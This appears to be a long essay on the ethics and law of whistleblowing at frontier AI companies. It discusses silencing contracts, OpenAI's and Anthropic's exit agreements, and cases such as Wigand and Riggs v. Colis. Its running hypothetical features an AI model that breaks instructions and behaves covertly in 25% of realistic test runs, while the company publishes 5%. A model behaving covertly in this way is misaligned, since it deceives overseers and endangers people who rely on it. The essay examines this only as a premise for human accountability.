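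A frontier AI company falls between these extremes. It publishes some of its test results and employs people to find faults, but it also keeps much secret and earns money by releasing models. If Ana's managers ignored her by mistake, then under the ethics of office she should take her concern to the next person up. If the directors knew what she had found and decided to release the model anyway, no one inside the company can correct them, and any duty to inform the public has to be based on what the company owes to outsiders.

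### The public's claim to know

Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, start from those outsiders. They argue that "political whistleblowing", the unauthorised disclosure of information that a government has classified, is justified if it meets conditions about communication, intent and public interest.

The whistleblower must give her audience as much information as it needs. She may not disclose anything she knows to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. The information must also matter to the public. Kumar and Santoro do not fully define the public interest, but they hold that the public has a "presumptive interest" in information that may concern its members, even if people later decide they don't care about it. A disclosure meets their condition when it reveals an injustice, or a violation of civil or political rights, that some members of the society have suffered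 without knowing it.

Kumar and Santoro's condition about intent is more doubtful. They propose a "harm test", which a whistleblower passes if the harm she risks by speaking is greater than the advantage she can expect from it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth, passes easily. But suppose a good law protected Ana's job and a publisher offered her a modest sum for her story. She would now fail the test, even though her evidence about the model was the same. If whistleblowers had to pass the test to be justified, every improvement in their protection would make it harder for them to be justified. Kumar and Santoro concede that a selfish disclosure can still benefit the public, and the people at risk have little reason to care about the whistleblower's motives if her evidence is sound.

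Kumar and Santoro also reply to Sagar, who thinks that officials who leak secrets ought to identify themselves so that the public can examine their motives. They answer that if an official's only safe options are silence and anonymous disclosure, disclosure is better, provided that it serves the public interest and comes with proper evidence. This would support Ana if she sent her results to the power companies anonymously because she had to protect her child's health insurance.

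Their account doesn't apply directly to companies. Citizens can demand an explanation from their government because it acts in their name and with their authority. OpenAI and Anthropic act only in their own names, so the public's claim to know what these companies are doing needs another justification.

A company that imposes a risk on outsiders can owe them information about it. A restaurant should tell its customers that a sauce contains peanuts, because it is exposing them to the danger and they need to know in order to protect themselves. It doesn't owe them the recipe or a look at its profits. In the same way, people whose electricity depends on a model have a claim to know that it failed a realistic test. Being curious about how the company trained the model, or about the chief executive's quarrels with the board, doesn't give them a claim to know those things too.

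Kumar and Santoro add that disclosure is "demanded", not just permissible, when only the potential whistleblower has the information. Read literally, this would rarely apply at a company, where a dozen people may have seen the same results. Each of them could say that she was not the only one who knew, and then no one would have a duty to speak. A better rule would be that they all share the duty until one of them has warned the public effectively. If Ana and Ben both know about the failed test, they can agree that the one with more savings will speak and the other will confirm the facts, but they can't each use the other's knowledge as an excuse to stay silent.

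### Free speech and loyalty

In *Dissolving the Moral Dilemma of Whistleblowing* (2007), the philosopher Lars Lindblom bases a right to warn on political liberty. He describes the usual dilemma as a conflict between the right to political free speech, which is central to liberal democracy, and the duty of loyalty to one's organisation, which shows consideration for one's associates. He argues that under John Rawls's theory of justice, employees have no duty of loyalty strong enough to create this conflict.

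Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their position in it. He thought they would protect certain basic liberties first, including freedom of political speech, and would not trade them for greater wealth or efficiency. Someone choosing this way would not know whether she would be a manager, a researcher or a person living near a dangerous factory. She would have little reason to want the researcher to stay silent out of loyalty to an employer when voters may need to decide the matter.

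Critics call this position extreme because it seems to permit every disclosure. Lindblom replies that one can reject the duty of loyalty and still consider harm. He would weigh the harm of a disclosure using the argument from democracy, which values free speech because citizens need it to govern themselves. This argument strongly supports disclosing Ana's results, since citizens may want a say in whether such models run software for power companies. The case for disclosing the exact questions that make a model explain a nerve agent is weak, because voters can debate the problem without them and a murderer could use them.

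Even if Lindblom is right about loyalty, Ana has still promised confidentiality. In *Charting Dissent*, Santoro and Kumar (2018) accept that a whistleblower has a right to free speech as a citizen, but deny that this right excuses or justifies breaking her contract. They argue that any right to blow the whistle must belong to her as a member of the organisation.

A follower of Rawls has a partial answer. Rawls regarded the basic liberties as inalienable, so an agreement to give one up has no force, even if made freely. This would give Ana an immunity, in Hohfeld's sense, against signing away her political speech. It would not void every confidentiality agreement, because most of what they cover is not political, and she could still criticise the company's plans in general terms without quoting its files. So free speech defends her well when she says she thinks the company is reckless, but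 when she publishes its test results, she also has to show that the danger outweighs her promise.

### The open letter's argument, step by step

The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* did not appeal to their own complicity, and they did not claim that any particular warning would prevent a disaster. They argued from accountability. With its unstated steps filled in, their argument runs roughly as follows:

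1. Advanced AI poses serious risks to the public, possibly including human extinction.
2. AI companies have information about these risks that outsiders lack, for instance about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work.
3. The companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and their special governance structures do not change this enough, so outsiders cannot rely on all of them to share the information voluntarily.
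4. The companies have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society, and no government oversees them effectively.
5. Current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies accountable to the public.
6. Confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation keep employees from doing so, and ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks are not yet regulated.
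7. A company that exposes the public to serious risks ought to be accountable to the public for them.
8. If a company ought to be accountable, and its employees are among the few people who can make it so, then it ought not to silence or punish them for this without a stronger reason.
9. So AI companies ought not to silence or punish employees who warn about these risks, unless they have a stronger reason.

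The seventh and eighth steps are moral, and the signatories mostly took them for granted. The claim that a company owes the public an account of serious risks is hard to reject, because rejecting it would mean that someone could expose strangers to a risk of death and owe them no explanation. The further claim that the company has a duty not to punish employees is more open to dispute. A manager could accept that Ana may speak and still deny that he must keep employing her. The best reply is that, in practice, few employees will speak if doing so ends their careers, so the accountability that the manager accepts in principle will not exist.

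The rest of the argument depends on facts that could change. Companies could publish more of their test results. A company with an unusually safe product could find that openness wins customers, which would weaken the claim about incentives. Katyal, writing mainly about discrimination by algorithms, likewise turned to whistleblowers because the public knew much less than the industry and legislators were reluctant to act. But legislators could still act, either by requiring companies to report dangers to a regulator or by protecting employees who reveal a danger that breaks no law.

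Such reforms would weaken the case for going to the press, but employees would still be needed. A regulator who received every official test of Ana's model would read that it broke its instructions in 5% of runs. That figure is accurate, but only someone who had rewritten the tasks would know how little it means. Regulators can also keep secrets. Bellaby (2017) warns in *The ethics of whistleblowing* that when the people who oversee intelligence agencies must also work in secret, they become another layer that nobody observes. An AI regulator that could never tell the public what it had learned would have the same weakness.

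The argument gives employees special protection because of what they know, so it does little for someone who repeats a general worry that any newspaper reader could have. It also concerns what companies owe their employees, and does not establish that employees have a duty to speak. Ana has a duty partly because customers are relying on her test. A colleague in accounts who saw the results by accident has the same claim not to lose his job for revealing them, but whether he has a duty to do so depends on how much harm he could prevent and how much he would have to sacrifice.

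## Does a contract that buys silence wrong the people at risk?

Suppose Ana's company, instead of ignoring her, offers her $2 million to resign and never discuss the model. She accepts freely. The people whose electricity depends on the model had no part in the deal, but they may still have a complaint against the company for making it.

A defender of the deal can reply that the public has no general claim to an employee's testimony. A researcher who resigns with vague worries and never mentions her old job does not usually wrong anyone. If she may keep quiet for nothing, it seems she may also keep quiet for money, since the freedom she gives up is her own. Garfield (1998), in *Promises of Silence*, asked whether people should be able to sell their silence as readily as they sell cotton. American law often lets them. Volokh (2000), in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*, thought that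 free speech law ruled out most attempts to stop people from sharing what they know about others, but he saw no constitutional problem with privacy secured by contract. Frank Easterbrook, later a federal judge, observed in 1981 that people waive constitutional rights every day, for instance in plea bargains.

This argument does not show that people who are free to keep quiet are also free to sell a promise of silence. People are free not to vote, but they may not take money to stay at home on election day. American criminal law does not ordinarily require anyone to report a crime, yet courts have long refused to enforce contracts to conceal one, as Garfield points out. A researcher who keeps quiet without being paid to can change her mind later if new evidence worries her, but once she has signed a contract, she risks a lawsuit by speaking. So even if the public has no claim to her warning,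 it may have a claim that nobody pay her to give up the choice.

### Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson and CBS

Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson, accused the company of misleading the public about its cigarettes. In 1995 he recorded an interview for the CBS news programme *60 Minutes*. CBS cancelled the broadcast that November because it feared the consequences of Wigand's contract with his former employer.

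Brown & Williamson had earlier sued Wigand for breaching a confidentiality agreement, and he had settled by signing a new one. It made everything he had learned through his job confidential, whether or not it was a trade secret, and barred him from saying anything that might reflect badly on the company or its products. CBS was not a party to the agreement, but under American law, someone who induces another person to break a contract may have to pay damages for "tortious interference", and the network feared being sued for this. Wigand refused to let CBS use the interview until it agreed to cover his losses if Brown & Williamson sued him for breach of contract.

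CBS aired the interview in February 1996, after other news organisations had published Wigand's accusations. By then a Kentucky court had issued a temporary order restraining him. His lawyers complained that the order had lasted four months without any judge reviewing the agreement it was based on. They argued that the agreement hid information about public health, but could not cite any contract case in which a court had refused enforcement for that reason.

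### Obstructing someone who wants to help

In a tavern in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, a man attacked David Riggs with a knife. Riggs's friend Danny Knapp started towards them, but another customer, John Colis, pointed a knife at Knapp and told him not to move. Riggs later sued Colis, who had never touched him. In *Riggs v. Colis* (1985), the Idaho Court of Appeals overturned a ruling that had ended the case before trial.

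The court relied on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Under section 326, anyone who intentionally prevents a third person from giving someone the aid they need to avoid physical harm is liable for the harm that results. Section 327 covers people who prevent aid through negligence. (The American Law Institute, which publishes these summaries, has since replaced this part, as *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties* (2011) notes, but the moral idea doesn't depend on the edition.)

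The judges did not ask whether Knapp had a duty to help. His freedom to stay in his seat did not entitle Colis to keep him there. Likewise, a company may not stop an employee from warning people just because she is free to say nothing.

Colis used a knife, whereas companies mostly use money. Suppose a man on a beach pays a strong swimmer $10,000 to let a stranger drown. He has made sure that no help comes, even if a court might hold that he did not "prevent" a rescue because the swimmer chose to stay on the sand. It would be strange if threatening the swimmer would wrong the stranger but paying her would not. Payment also turns into something like a threat once an employee changes her mind, as when Wigand was willing to talk and Brown & Williamson went to court to keep him quiet.

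Colis claimed that he had drawn his knife in self-defence, and the court sent the case back because a jury could reasonably disbelieve him. A company can likewise claim that it wrote a clause to protect its designs. That claim is often true of standard terms that employees sign before anyone knows of a danger, though a company that didn't consider what warnings those terms might stop has been careless, as in section 327. The claim is much harder to believe when the company pays Ana for her silence just after she reports the danger.

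Obstruction does not explain every case, though. The Idaho court required that someone actually prevented the aid, so if Ana would have stayed silent anyway, the company obstructed nobody. Yet people would still have good reason to object if a company bought its whole staff's silence without knowing who would have talked.

### Exposing people to a danger and removing their recourse

The man on the beach would have done something worse if he had also pushed the stranger into the water. A company that buys silence about its own product is in a similar position, because it created the risk. People exposed to a risk can normally contest it by demanding a safer product, complaining to a regulator or suing, but they need information to do any of this. By buying silence, the company keeps that information from them and leaves them exposed with no way to respond.

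Ronald Elwell was a safety engineer at General Motors for 28 years and helped the company analyse lawsuits over fires in its pickup trucks. He and the company later sued each other and settled, and he accepted a court order that barred him from testifying in cases about its products without its consent. People suing General Motors over the trucks wanted him as a witness. Most of the courts they asked let him testify despite the order, and in 1998 the US Supreme Court held that a Michigan court's order could not stop a witness from testifying in courts elsewhere. Elwell may have had no duty to seek these people out, but General Motors had sold the trucks and tried to remove evidence that could help hold it responsible. Garfield quotes the philosopher David Luban, who wrote that the parties to a secret settlement were "passing on costs to third parties not at the table".

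The loss of recourse also explains the Wigand case better than obstruction does. People who wanted to sue the company or regulate it needed to know what it had known about its products, and few outsiders could have told them. By 1995 cigarette packets had carried health warnings for decades, so smokers did not need the *60 Minutes* interview to learn that smoking could kill, and it is hard to name one who would have escaped cancer if CBS had shown it in November.

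A company can avoid this wrong by disclosing the danger. If Ana's managers tell the power companies that the model did badly on her rewritten tasks, the power companies can insist on another test. The managers could then fairly ask her to keep her logs private.

Ana's contract adds a wrong to the company's own concealment. Suppose each of two factories hides how badly it pollutes its local river, and one also pays the only laboratory that tests its river to stop testing. Neighbours of the other factory may still find out, but the factory that paid the laboratory has deliberately removed that chance for its own neighbours. Ana's company does the same to the people at risk when it pays for her silence.

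### What listeners lose

In 1991 the US Supreme Court decided *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, in which newspapers had named a source after promising him anonymity. The majority held that the law could make newspapers keep such promises, partly because they had imposed the restriction on themselves. Justice David Souter dissented, arguing that the value of free speech depends partly on how much the public needs the information, and that the freedom does not belong to the speaker alone.

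Garfield draws on this dissent. He accepts that the public cannot force anyone to speak, but he thinks it may object when someone sells her right to speak and the sale goes against the public's interest. His examples include U.S. Healthcare, a health insurer whose contracts barred doctors from saying anything that could undermine patients' confidence in the company. In 1995 David Himmelstein, a professor at Harvard Medical School, publicly criticised the clause and the financial incentives the insurer gave its doctors. A doctor who found the contract profitable had little reason to object to the clause, since it mainly harmed patients. They could not judge a doctor's advice properly without knowing how the insurer paid him, so even patients who never came to physical harm lost information they needed.

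The philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2011) offers a deeper reason to care about listeners. In *A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, she criticises theories that favour the speaker or the listener, or that treat their interests as unrelated. Her own theory treats both as thinkers. Scanlon (2011), commenting on her article, reproduces her list of a thinker's interests, which includes believing and understanding true things about the forces in the thinker's environment. A woman who relies on power companies that use a faulty model has this interest, and she never agreed to the contract that keeps her ignorant.

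Bresolin (2026) emphasises in *Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Theory of Freedom of Speech* that Shiffrin's theory defends more than just listeners. Ana loses something as a thinker too, because she can no longer share her results with outsiders who might show her she was wrong.

It is uncertain how far the theory applies to companies. In her *Reply to Critics*, Shiffrin asks why it would not condemn private limits on thought as well as government ones. A theory that condemned all private limits would rule out confidences between friends. But people can still learn most of what they need to know about the world when a friend keeps a secret, whereas if a company buys the silence of the only people who tested a model, nobody else can provide what they know.

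Silence can also harm people who have experienced the same wrong. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses an article on contracts that silence survivors of sexual harassment. According to the review, these contracts weaken both the survivors and the movements that seek change on their behalf.

But listeners have some interest in almost anything true, so whether that interest makes a contract wrongful depends on how badly they need the information. For grave risks, the loss of recourse is a firmer basis for the complaint, because it depends on what the company has done to people rather than on how much they want to know.

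### A bargain that leaves out the people who pay for it

Suppose the company expects a public warning to cost it $10 million in delayed sales, and Ana would give up her freedom to speak for anything above $500,000. Both gain if the company pays her $2 million to stay silent, the company by $8 million and Ana by $1.5 million.

Five million households get their electricity from the power companies. If Ana spoke, the power companies would insist on another test, which would cut the chance of a long blackout from 3% to 1%. A long blackout would cost each household $1,000 on average. Her silence costs each household an expected $20 (2% of $1,000), or $100 million in total, which is more than ten times what Ana and the company gain.

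If the households could bid for Ana's warning, they would easily outbid the company. At $3 each they would raise $15 million, and the company would pay at most $10 million. But they don't know there is anything to bid for, and Ana can't tell them what the warning is about without revealing it. Even if they heard a rumour, nobody would organise five million households to save $20, and each household would prefer to let the others pay. Economists call a cost that a bargain imposes on outsiders an externality. *The Social Cost of Contract*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, goes further and describes every contract as a bargain that implicitly involves the public.

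Letting households bid against the company for the warning would not make the deal fair, however. Parents should not have to outbid a toymaker to learn that its toys contain lead, and households should not have to buy a warning about a danger the company created. So the complaint is that the bargain is unfair as well as a waste of money.

Now suppose that Ana's silence costs households an average of 20 cents each, or $1 million in total. The gains exceed the losses, so anyone who cares only about totals would approve. Households could still object that the company traded away their safety without asking them, though most people accept that delivery vans impose small risks on strangers without their consent. If nobody stands to lose more than 20 cents, the complaint is too slight to matter much, but if the average includes a man on a home ventilator who would die in a blackout, he has a serious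 complaint, however small the total.

### If the danger is unreal, the clause unused or others free to speak

Suppose investigators later find that Ana's rewritten tasks were faulty and the model was safe all along. Her silence then deprived nobody of protection, and nobody would have a claim under section 326, because there was no physical harm. But the company did not know the model was safe when it paid her. It risked other people's safety, as a drunk driver does even when he gets home without hitting anyone.

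The company would have a better defence if independent experts had repeated her test and found nothing wrong. It might then pay for silence only to prevent a baseless panic, and people would have little to complain about. But it would still do better to publish the experts' findings, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company is paying to suppress a false alarm or a true one.

A clause can silence people without any court ever upholding it, though companies sometimes defend one by pointing out that they never enforced it. A threat can work without being carried out. Colis never used his knife on Knapp, and CBS withdrew its interview before Brown & Williamson had sued it. Brown & Williamson dropped its case against Wigand in 1997, as part of a proposed settlement between the tobacco industry and American states. Even a legally void clause can silence people, because most employees don't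 know which terms a court would strike out and can't afford to find out. A company may also have held back from suing only because it feared bad publicity. Garfield thinks U.S. Healthcare would have looked bad if it had sued a doctor for talking, and the insurer dropped its clause once the public knew about it.

OpenAI's assurance that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity did not answer the public's complaint about its exit papers. A clause is harmless to outsiders only if it has no influence on the people who signed it, for instance because they all know the company has waived it.

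If Ben also knows about the failed test and remains free to speak, silencing Ana takes less from the public, but it still takes something, because reporters and regulators are more likely to believe two witnesses than one. Suppose ten people know, and the company buys their silence one after another. It wrote all ten contracts for the same purpose, so it would be absurd to conclude that only the tenth wronged anyone because somebody else was still free to talk after each of the first nine. The fair way to judge a company that gives the same contract to everyone who leaves is by the combined effect of all the contracts.

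### Whether the employee shares the wrong

Garfield imagines a man who carelessly breaks his neighbour's window and pays the only witness not to tell her. He thinks a court should not enforce the contract, because the man's only reason for secrecy is to hide what he did and the neighbour needs to know whom to ask for compensation. The witness has also behaved badly. Keeping quiet without payment would only have been unhelpful, but she profits from keeping the neighbour from finding out. If Ana accepts $2 million after seeing her results, she does the same with far more at stake, and so shares the wrong with her company.

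Many employees who sign are much less to blame. A new recruit who accepts a standard clause on her first day doesn't know of any danger to conceal. Wigand signed his second agreement to settle a lawsuit, and staff leaving OpenAI signed to keep what they had already earned. In both cases the company created the pressure, so it should bear most of the responsibility for the silence that followed.

A victim who takes money to stay silent is in a different position from a paid witness, because she is settling her own claim. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, makes it a crime to take money for not reporting an offence, but it gives a defence to a victim who accepts no more than she believes she is owed for her loss. Her claim to compensation is a reason to judge her gently, though her silence may still expose the next victim to harm.

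If Ana later decides to speak, she may have to give the money back. According to Garfield, a court that refuses to enforce such a contract can either let the employee keep the money or order its return. Ana should offer to return it, because she was paid for a silence she no longer provides. But she should not wait to speak until she can afford to repay it, because the power companies need the warning even if she has already spent the money on a house.

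### Whether a promise to conceal a danger binds at all

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that a promise to do something immoral has no force, because otherwise people could escape any duty by promising somebody not to fulfil it. If Ana has a duty to warn the power companies, she can't get rid of it by promising her employer to keep quiet.

Sidgwick saw that a promise not to act sometimes removes a duty. Someone who has promised a friend all the money he can spare no longer has a duty to give it to a hospital. A promise of confidentiality could likewise cancel a weak duty to mention a minor fault, but not a duty to prevent deaths.

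Other philosophers think that even wicked promises create an obligation. *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* argues that a binding promise can conflict with a duty the promiser already had. Alida Liberman presumes that nobody may promise to drive the getaway car for a robbery, but that anyone who makes that commitment has still made a promise. She names Shiffrin among the philosophers who disagree.

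Both sides can agree that the driver should stay at home and that Ana should warn. They would disagree about whether she then owes the company an explanation, as she would for breaking a legitimate promise. Sidgwick's view is more convincing here, because a getaway driver who stays at home hardly seems to owe the robbers an apology.

His argument does not help an employee who is free to warn but has no duty to, because her silence would not be immoral, and so neither is promising it. She is released from her promise because it wrongs the people at risk. The company had no right to ask for it, because it was protecting its own comfort by keeping a warning from them. Like the landlord who made his plumber promise to keep quiet about a gas leak, the company can't complain of betrayal when she speaks, even if she had no duty to.

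### The public-policy limit on contracts

Judges in the United States can also refuse to enforce a contract because of its effect on the public. The usual starting point is section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, under which a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so or if a public policy against enforcing it "clearly" outweighs the interest in enforcing it.

LibreTexts' *Bargains Made Illegal by Common Law* lists what judges weigh when deciding whether to enforce a contract term that conflicts with public policy. In favour of enforcement, they consider what the parties expected, what someone would forfeit if the court refused, and any public interest in upholding the term. Against it, they consider how strong the opposing policy is, whether refusing would further that policy, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how directly the misconduct relates to the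 term. A court quoted in RVCC's *Legality* adds the extent of the public harm and the moral quality of the parties' conduct.

Garfield starts from two fairly settled points of law, that courts uphold promises to protect trade secrets and strike down promises to conceal crimes. For contracts between these two kinds, he proposes that courts weigh the interest in confidentiality against the public's interest in disclosure, and look at how other laws have balanced the two.

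In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a confidentiality clause. The owner of an oil company had hired a firm to survey a well, and the contract forbade the firm to tell any third party about the results. The survey showed that the company was taking oil from under adjoining land. The firm's employees told the landowners, and the oil company sued for breach of contract. The court reasoned that the injury to the landowners could be the same whether or not the company had committed a crime.

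In Ana's case, these considerations mostly favour disclosure. The company expected silence and paid for it, but it would forfeit little if she returned the money. It has no legitimate interest in letting customers rely on a misleading figure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court distinguished the loss of a trade secret from the loss of sales when people learn that a product has harmful side effects. The safety of millions of people weighs against enforcing the contract, as does the fact that the company deliberately bought silence about this very danger. Refusing to enforce it would directly help Ana warn those people.

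Ana could still lose. Courts sometimes treat health and safety studies as trade secrets, because a competitor could use them to avoid paying for its own studies. Garfield therefore considers a ban on revealing research results a harder case than a ban on telling someone about a theft. Ana would strengthen her position by disclosing the failure rate without explaining how she built the test.

Garfield also suggests that an employer could not sue an employee for revealing its wrongdoing, but might be free to dismiss her unless some other law protects her. In Hohfeld's terms, she would have an immunity against the contract but no claim against retaliation.

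More seriously, judges apply this limit only after someone has broken the contract. *The Social Cost of Contract* describes such review as the least known and most unsettled way of limiting the harm contracts do to the public, and an English judge in 1824 called public policy "a very unruly horse". Ana therefore has to decide whether to speak without knowing whether a court would find the clause void, and she may have to pay damages if she guesses wrong. Even CBS was unwilling to take that risk. Legislators can spare people this uncertainty by banning a type of clause in advance. By September 1996, less than a year after Himmelstein's criticism of U.S. Healthcare, sixteen states had outlawed clauses that stopped doctors from speaking openly to their patients.

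## How non-disparagement clauses differ from confidentiality clauses

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising a company, while a confidentiality clause forbids revealing its secrets, and a company needs different reasons for each. Legislators who want to ban silencing terms in advance therefore first have to decide which ones to ban. Exit papers often contain both clauses, and news stories tend to call the whole package an "NDA".

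| | Non-disparagement clause | Confidentiality clause |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Criticising the company | Revealing specified non-public information |
| Is truth a defence? | Usually not | No |
| Is it a defence that the facts are already public? | Not if the employee adds criticism | Usually |
| How long it lasts | Often for life | Usually until the information becomes public |
| What it protects | Reputation | Designs, plans, security and customers' data |
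| How the company enforces it | Under the contract | Under the contract and, for trade secrets, under statute |

Defamation law already lets a company sue someone who damages it with false statements of fact. A non-disparagement clause may make such a case easier to win, but it mainly adds control over true statements and honest opinions. A confidentiality clause also restricts true statements that reveal secrets, but it usually doesn't restrict opinions.

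If a court strikes out the contract, the company can no longer stop honest criticism, but it can still sue over stolen trade secrets, because statutes protect those without any agreement.

### Four things Ana might tell a reporter

Suppose Ana has resigned and signed both clauses in their usual forms. She wants to tell a reporter, "I left because I no longer trust the leadership on safety." Saying this would break the non-disparagement clause, because it makes the managers look bad, but not the confidentiality clause, because it reveals only her own opinion.

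She could instead point out that the company's published report gives a 5% rate of covert behaviour, and add that releasing such a model was reckless. Anyone may repeat the published figure, but calling the release reckless breaks her non-disparagement clause. A columnist who has never met anyone at the company could print the same criticism, because the clause restricts only the people best placed to know whether the criticism is true.

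If Ana says "On realistic tasks the rate was 25%", she reveals an unpublished test result and breaks the confidentiality clause. She may or may not also be disparaging the company. She stated the number without comment, but the company's lawyers could argue that she gave it to a reporter to cause embarrassment. If the rate had been 1%, revealing it would still have broken the confidentiality clause, but nobody would have called it disparaging.

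Finally, she could describe how the company designed the model. Even if she praised the design, this would break the confidentiality clause, and the company might also sue her under trade-secret law. A competitor would learn a lot from her description, but most of the people at risk would learn very little.

The safety argument for secrecy therefore does not justify a ban on criticism, because an attacker cannot use Ana's distrust of her managers to build a weapon. Even Joshua Achiam, who thought the open letter's demands about confidential information were dangerous, accepted this. In the thread that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that a request limited to discussing risk without confidential material would have been "perfectly sufficient".

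### The wording of OpenAI's papers

The general release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff contained both clauses. Signers agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about the company to any third party. "Defamatory" and "libelous" already cover damaging falsehoods, so "disparaging" and "derogatory" add something only if they cover true statements and opinions. The release had no exception for either. It also protected OpenAI's officers, employees, lawyers and equity holders, so criticising a large investor might have been a breach.

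The promise applied only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". An employee who told a friend over dinner that her managers were careless was probably safe. If she told a newspaper, she could argue that she meant to protect the public, not to hurt OpenAI. But it is hard to warn people about a company's conduct without harming its reputation, and she could not know whether an arbitrator would judge her statement by its aim or by its likely effect.

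OpenAI's non-disparagement clause had no end date. A researcher who signed it in 2020 would have given up the freedom to criticise how OpenAI handled GPT-4, a model that did not yet exist. Most people can judge roughly what they lose by keeping quiet about the past, but nobody could have known what this clause would cover in ten years.

Signatories also had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". They could tell only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant, a spouse or partner, their parents and their children, and they were liable if any of these people told anyone else. A former employee could not warn a friend still at OpenAI about the papers he would be asked to sign when he left, or tell a reporter that she had no comment because she had promised not to criticise the company.

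People who have never signed a non-disparagement agreement can say so publicly, and readers can then wonder about those who stay silent. Internet companies use the same device, called a "canary", to hint that they have received a secret government order. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, collected such statements from former staff. The method worked only in part, because people also stay silent when they are busy or don't want to get involved.

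OpenAI's exit letter gave employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units, but the release became void unless they signed it within seven days. By signing, they also confirmed that they had acted without duress and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to. It is odd to ask someone to confirm this when she has a week to decide whether to risk most of her savings.

Employees got nothing new in return for signing. Contract law generally doesn't let one side impose new terms on the other without promising something new in exchange. *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued on similar grounds that the agreement was unenforceable. The post was not based on a reading of the contracts, and it warned that California law might change its conclusion.

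The operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), one of the companies through which OpenAI managed staff equity, required departing staff to sign a "general release of claims", which is a promise not to sue over past events. OpenAI could have replied to critics that staff had therefore agreed from the start to sign a release, but someone who read those words would have expected to give up only their right to sue. The agreement also said the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", but it is a stretch to read that as permission to add a lifelong ban on criticism.

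Signing didn't make the equity secure either. If OpenAI proved that a former employee had broken the agreement, it could take the equity back and recover its legal fees. A private arbitrator would have heard most disputes, so the public might never have learned which statement OpenAI objected to.

The Aestas, LLC agreement also let the company buy out a former employee's interest at any time for its "fair market value", so she would have lost any later rise in its value. The company could also remove a member if it judged in good faith that her continued membership was materially harmful to the company, and then cancel her units. It is unclear whether OpenAI could have used the removal power against a critic who had already resigned, but she would have had to pay a lawyer for an opinion before she spoke.

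### Anthropic's terms and what the companies promise now

Anthropic's old terms were milder. McCandlish wrote in a July 2024 statement that the company had put standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. Companies usually offer severance pay to people they dismiss or lay off, and someone who turns it down typically loses a few weeks' or months' extra pay but keeps everything she has earned.

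But some of Anthropic's agreements were also secret. McCandlish first wrote that a few had been unclear about whether people could mention them. One former employee replied that the agreement they had signed plainly forbade it. McCandlish then explained that he did not deny that Anthropic had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and meant only that everyone was now free to disclose having signed one. Until then, silence from Anthropic's former staff was as hard for outsiders to interpret as silence from OpenAI's.

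McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would not enforce the old clauses against people who raised safety concerns. This promise was narrower than a full release, because a former employee who wanted to criticise the company's lobbying would have had to guess whether Anthropic considered lobbying a safety matter. At least one former employee asked about this and later reported being fully released.

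Anthropic then made a more general commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. From October 2024, the policy provided that any non-disparagement clause the company offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 and describes the new governance commitments as similar to the previous ones.

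OpenAI promised in May 2024 to drop its non-disparagement terms, but thezvi objected that it had told people who had already signed only that it did not intend to enforce the old clauses, which is different from cancelling them. That October, OpenAI (2024) published a policy saying employees should feel free to raise concerns "without fear of reprisal". The revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith, and OpenAI (2026) says it covers AI safety as well as breaches of law or company policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company.

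A company can have a good policy on raising concerns and still ask people to sign a restrictive agreement when they leave. OpenAI's exit papers of 2024 became public only because former employees gave them to a journalist, and AI companies do not routinely publish such papers. Someone considering a job at one of these companies would be wise to ask for the exit agreement before she accepts, when she has the least to lose by refusing to sign.

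### For and against a ban on criticism

Companies have some legitimate reasons to stop former staff from disparaging them. Suppose a company dismisses a manager for bullying, and she tells a newspaper that she was punished for being honest. The company may be unable to respond without exposing the junior colleagues who complained about her. Suing her for defamation would take years and could force those colleagues to testify. A non-disparagement clause prevents this kind of public dispute, in which the company can't explain its decision.

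People who have fallen out may also want the quarrel to end. If a company pays a dismissed employee six months' salary and she spends those six months attacking it in interviews, it will probably offer the next person less. Employees as a group could therefore lose money if the law banned non-disparagement clauses. A mutual clause also gives the employee some protection, since her old managers are also barred from telling reporters that she was incompetent. This helps justify OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to keep their mutual agreements in force, because it would be unfair to release only one side.

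These are good reasons to restrict what people say about a personal quarrel, but much weaker reasons to restrict what they say about danger. Ana can promise to keep quiet about her quarrels with the head of testing and still be free to say that the model needs another test. The company can answer that criticism by publishing its results, without exposing anyone's private complaint. A mutual agreement can make the same exception for the company, so that it may explain why it thinks Ana misread her data.

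Some bitter former employees will present their grudges as safety concerns, and an arbitrator may sometimes struggle to decide whether "the chief executive can't be trusted" is about safety or about a missed promotion. But the company can still sue over invented facts, and if the employee is free to speak, readers can hear the warning and make allowances for a known grudge.

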